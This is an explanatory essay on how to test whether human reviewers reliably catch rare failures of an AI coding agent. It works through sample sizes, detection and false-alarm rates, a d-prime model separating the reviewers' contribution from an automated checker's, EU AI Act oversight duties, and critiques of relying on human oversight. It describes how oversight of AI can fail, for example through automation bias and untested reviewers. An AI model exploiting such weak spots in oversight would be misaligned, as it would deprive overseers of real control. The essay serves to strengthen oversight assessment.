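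The company can't get these numbers by waiting for real failures. Ten reviewers can together expect to encounter 8.8 serious failures a year, so reaching 59 would take 59 ÷ 8.8 = 6.7 years. Reaching 59 failures of one particular kind would take about 134 years, and the agent would change many times before then. The record would also overstate how often reviewers catch failures, because many misses are never discovered.

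Even 59 test cases are too few if the company divides them among the 20 kinds of failure. Each kind would appear about three times, and catching all three supports a detection rate of only 37% for that kind. Showing a 95% detection rate for every kind separately would take 1,180 faulty cases per reviewer, or about 79 hours at 4 minutes each, not counting sound cases. It makes more sense to demand strong evidence for the few most harmful kinds and accept a weaker, combined result for the others.

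Pooling reviewers saves time, but the result supports a claim only about the group's average. If ten reviewers catch all of 60 different cases between them, each person has seen only six, and six out of six supports an individual rate of just 61%. The evidence would be weaker still if all ten reviewed the same six cases, because one easy case would produce ten hits.

Testing the false alarm rate takes more cases because the acceptable rate is lower. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a reviewer would have to review 299 sound cases without flagging any. Ordinary work supplies 200 changes a day, nearly all of them sound, so the company only needs to follow up each flag and record whether it was justified.

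### Beating the AI, or doing no worse than the person

Once the company has a detection rate, it can compare it with the two standards from Schlicker and colleagues, which are that the person and AI together should do better than the AI alone and no worse than the person alone. The same arrangement can meet one standard without meeting the other.

Suppose the payments company's reviewers use an automated checker that marks suspicious changes. In these invented results, everyone wrongly flags 5% of sound changes.

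| State of the checker | Faults caught by checker alone | By reviewer alone | By both together | Better than checker alone? | No worse than reviewer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 80% | 60% | 75% | No | Yes |
| Failing without warning | 10% | 60% | 40% | Yes | No |

When the checker works well, the reviewer benefits from it but overrules it too often, so the company would catch more faults by following the checker alone. When it fails, she catches faults it misses, but she also lets through some she would have caught on her own, because she trusts the checker when it flags nothing.

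Overseers can therefore outperform an AI simply because the AI is bad. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was wrong every time, so physicians could have beaten it by classifying a single recording correctly. An organisation that relies on people to protect against a failing AI should require them to perform at least as well as they would without the AI, and should test this with an AI that is failing.

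The company also has to choose what to count, and accuracy is a poor measure for rare failures because it gives a harmless delay the same weight as a disaster. Among 50,000 changes, the agent makes one serious mistake. If the ideal reviewer described earlier checks them all, she lets through an average of 0.62 faulty changes but holds up about 120 sound ones. That is over 100 times as many wrong decisions as with no review. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, though, her review reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 1,000 false alarms to about 740.

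Neither comparison guarantees much safety. If the checker catches 5% of faults, the reviewer 10% and the two together 12%, they pass both comparisons but miss 88% of faults. An assessor should also set a minimum detection rate, based on how much harm the organisation can accept.

### Separating the person's contribution from the checker's

A reviewer who does well with a checker may be contributing a lot or almost nothing. Gan and Gan separate the two by testing the same people with and without it. As in their model of skill loss, they assume that independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared. Their numerical illustration gives these values:

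| Who takes the test | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|
| People without specialist training, no checker | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Reviewers without the checker | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25, and the reviewers' specialist skill contributes 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46. With this checker, the middle one from the earlier comparison, reviewers detect 91.1% of errors, but they detect 50.0% when it first fails. An assessor who saw only the 91.1% could not tell how reviewers would perform during an outage.

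Testing the checker by itself shows whether reviewers make full use of it. In the illustration they do, because the checker's own score of 6.25 equals the amount it adds to theirs. Suppose instead that real reviewers reached a d′ of only 2.4 with the checker. Their squared score would be 5.76, so the checker would be adding 3.05 instead of 6.25, and the reviewers would be doing slightly worse than the checker alone.

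The reviewers might be deferring to the checker, or the checker might mainly detect faults they already notice. The gap could also arise because the checker gives only a pass or fail, which discards some of its evidence. The calculation gives the combined loss but doesn't show how much each cause contributes. The company could test for deference separately by giving reviewers cases the checker gets wrong and counting how often they abandon a correct first judgement.

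Gan and Gan recommend repeating the checker's own test on new cases from current work. If its d′ has fallen, the checker may be failing unnoticed, perhaps because the code has changed.

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the reviewers' unaided d′ is about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to catching between about a third and two-thirds of errors. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

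The 200-case test can show that reviewers are far from a target of 90% detection, which would need a squared d′ of 8.56 instead of 2.71. It can't reliably detect the 0.37 drop in squared d′ that the model predicts after one period without practice, because the standard error is about 0.8. Averaging across all 50 payments reviewers could reduce the standard error to about 0.11 if their errors were independent. That might be enough to detect a general decline, but not to identify which reviewers had declined.

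### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its fourth paragraph requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop the system.

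The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think normal use may create certain serious risks, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep logs for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

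The two articles set no minimum detection rate and do not specify how often an overseer should practise failures or how many failures a test should include. "Necessary competence" could reasonably include the ability to catch a failure that appears once in 50,000 cases, but the deployer has to work out what the term means. Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how people should keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify it for periods when an automated component is unavailable.

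Requiring awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In the spacecraft experiment described earlier, a warning alone gave people little protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For instance, a provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the payments company sets each reviewer's workload of 200 changes a day.

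Both articles are law, but the duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
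| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

The exception for existing systems could leave many overseers outside the rules for years. The payments company's coding agent may not count as high-risk, so its lawyers would have to check the definitions.

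The 2026 regulation leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some products if other EU laws give equal or better protection. It also weakens the duty in Article 4, which covers general knowledge of AI among staff. Companies must now support the development of that knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An organisation could comply with Article 4 by running a course, but Article 26 would still require its overseers to be competent.

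The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles. It could use those guidelines to recommend testing overseers on failures they have not seen before, which would clarify "necessary competence" without changing the law.

### Whether to rely on human oversight at all

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that these policies can do harm. People often cannot provide the oversight that the policies expect, but their presence makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage it causes.

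Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a case in which blame fell mainly on the overseer. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian it had failed to classify correctly. Its safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. The driver was inattentive, but that was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a car that hardly ever needs help.

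Htin proposes that courts treat a deployer as negligent if it fails to train overseers for the system's failures. A hospital, for example, could be liable if its doctors had never practised on a simulation in which the diagnostic AI invented a finding. Liability would give employers a financial reason to provide training, though courts would still need evidence about which training works.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) criticise the idea that putting a person in the process is enough. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, they argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button, for example, is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They still think human oversight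 of agents will always be necessary, because better agents will fail less often but will never stop failing.

Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful that organisations can make oversight effective. They want organisations to choose overseers deliberately, match their skills to the task, and give them suitable tools and enough time. Developers and compliance staff would share the work, so that no one person has to catch everything. They accept that some oversight may be humanly impossible and that a poor design can create an illusion of control. Their paper provides a framework and a template, but no experimental evidence that using them prevents more harm.

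The two sides agree that having a person present does not prove that oversight works. They differ mainly over what should happen before anyone knows whether it does. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, then submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. Walter (2023), writing about the draft AI Act, similarly recommends using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that particular case.

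One objection is that imperfect oversight still prevents some harm. If the payments company removed ideal reviewers, the 17 or so serious failures they catch each year would get through.

That is a good argument for keeping reviewers if the company will use the agent anyway. But suppose its directors approved the agent only because they believed that reviewers would miss about four failures a year, or 10%, when they actually miss 27. Had the directors known this, they would have rejected the agent, so having reviewers has led to more harm than it prevented. Whether oversight makes people safer therefore depends partly on what the organisation would have done without it.

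For rare failures, the critics seem right to put the burden of proof on the organisation. An untested overseer can work for years without anyone learning whether they would catch a failure, so an organisation that waits for experience is assuming that they would. Green's public review suits a government agency better than a private company, but any company could run the test before it relies on the overseer.

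### Results that should lead an assessor to reject the claim

An assessor will often receive records that look like evidence of oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring review times, overrides, escalations and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. They point out that if people approve most outputs unchanged, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality. At the payments company, even an ideal reviewer would approve more than 99% of changes, so an assessor can't tell from a high approval rate which explanation is true. The share of planted errors that the reviewer catches is much more informative.

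Rejecting a claim is also different from proving that an overseer is bad. A reviewer who catches 57 of 59 failures may well catch 95% or more in the long run, but her result supports a rate of only about 90%. The organisation can lower its claim, test more cases or add another safeguard. The assessor should reject the claim as it stands after any of these findings:

| Finding | Why the claim fails |
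|---|---|
| The organisation has counted approvals or training hours but has not tested detection | Nobody knows whether the overseers catch failures |
| Overseers caught 20 of 20 failures, and the organisation claims 95% detection | The result supports only 86% |
| They caught the kinds they had practised but few of those held back from training | The claim can cover only the practised kinds |
| They flagged far more sound cases in the test than they do at work | They will probably catch fewer failures at work than the test suggests |
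| They did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong | The AI weakens the safeguard when the organisation needs it most |
| Detection fell below the minimum without the checker, and work would continue during an outage | The organisation has no adequate safeguard during the outage |
| They recognised the failure after the time limit, or had no authority to stop it | They would not have prevented the harm |
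| The system has changed substantially since the test | The result may not apply to the failures it produces now |
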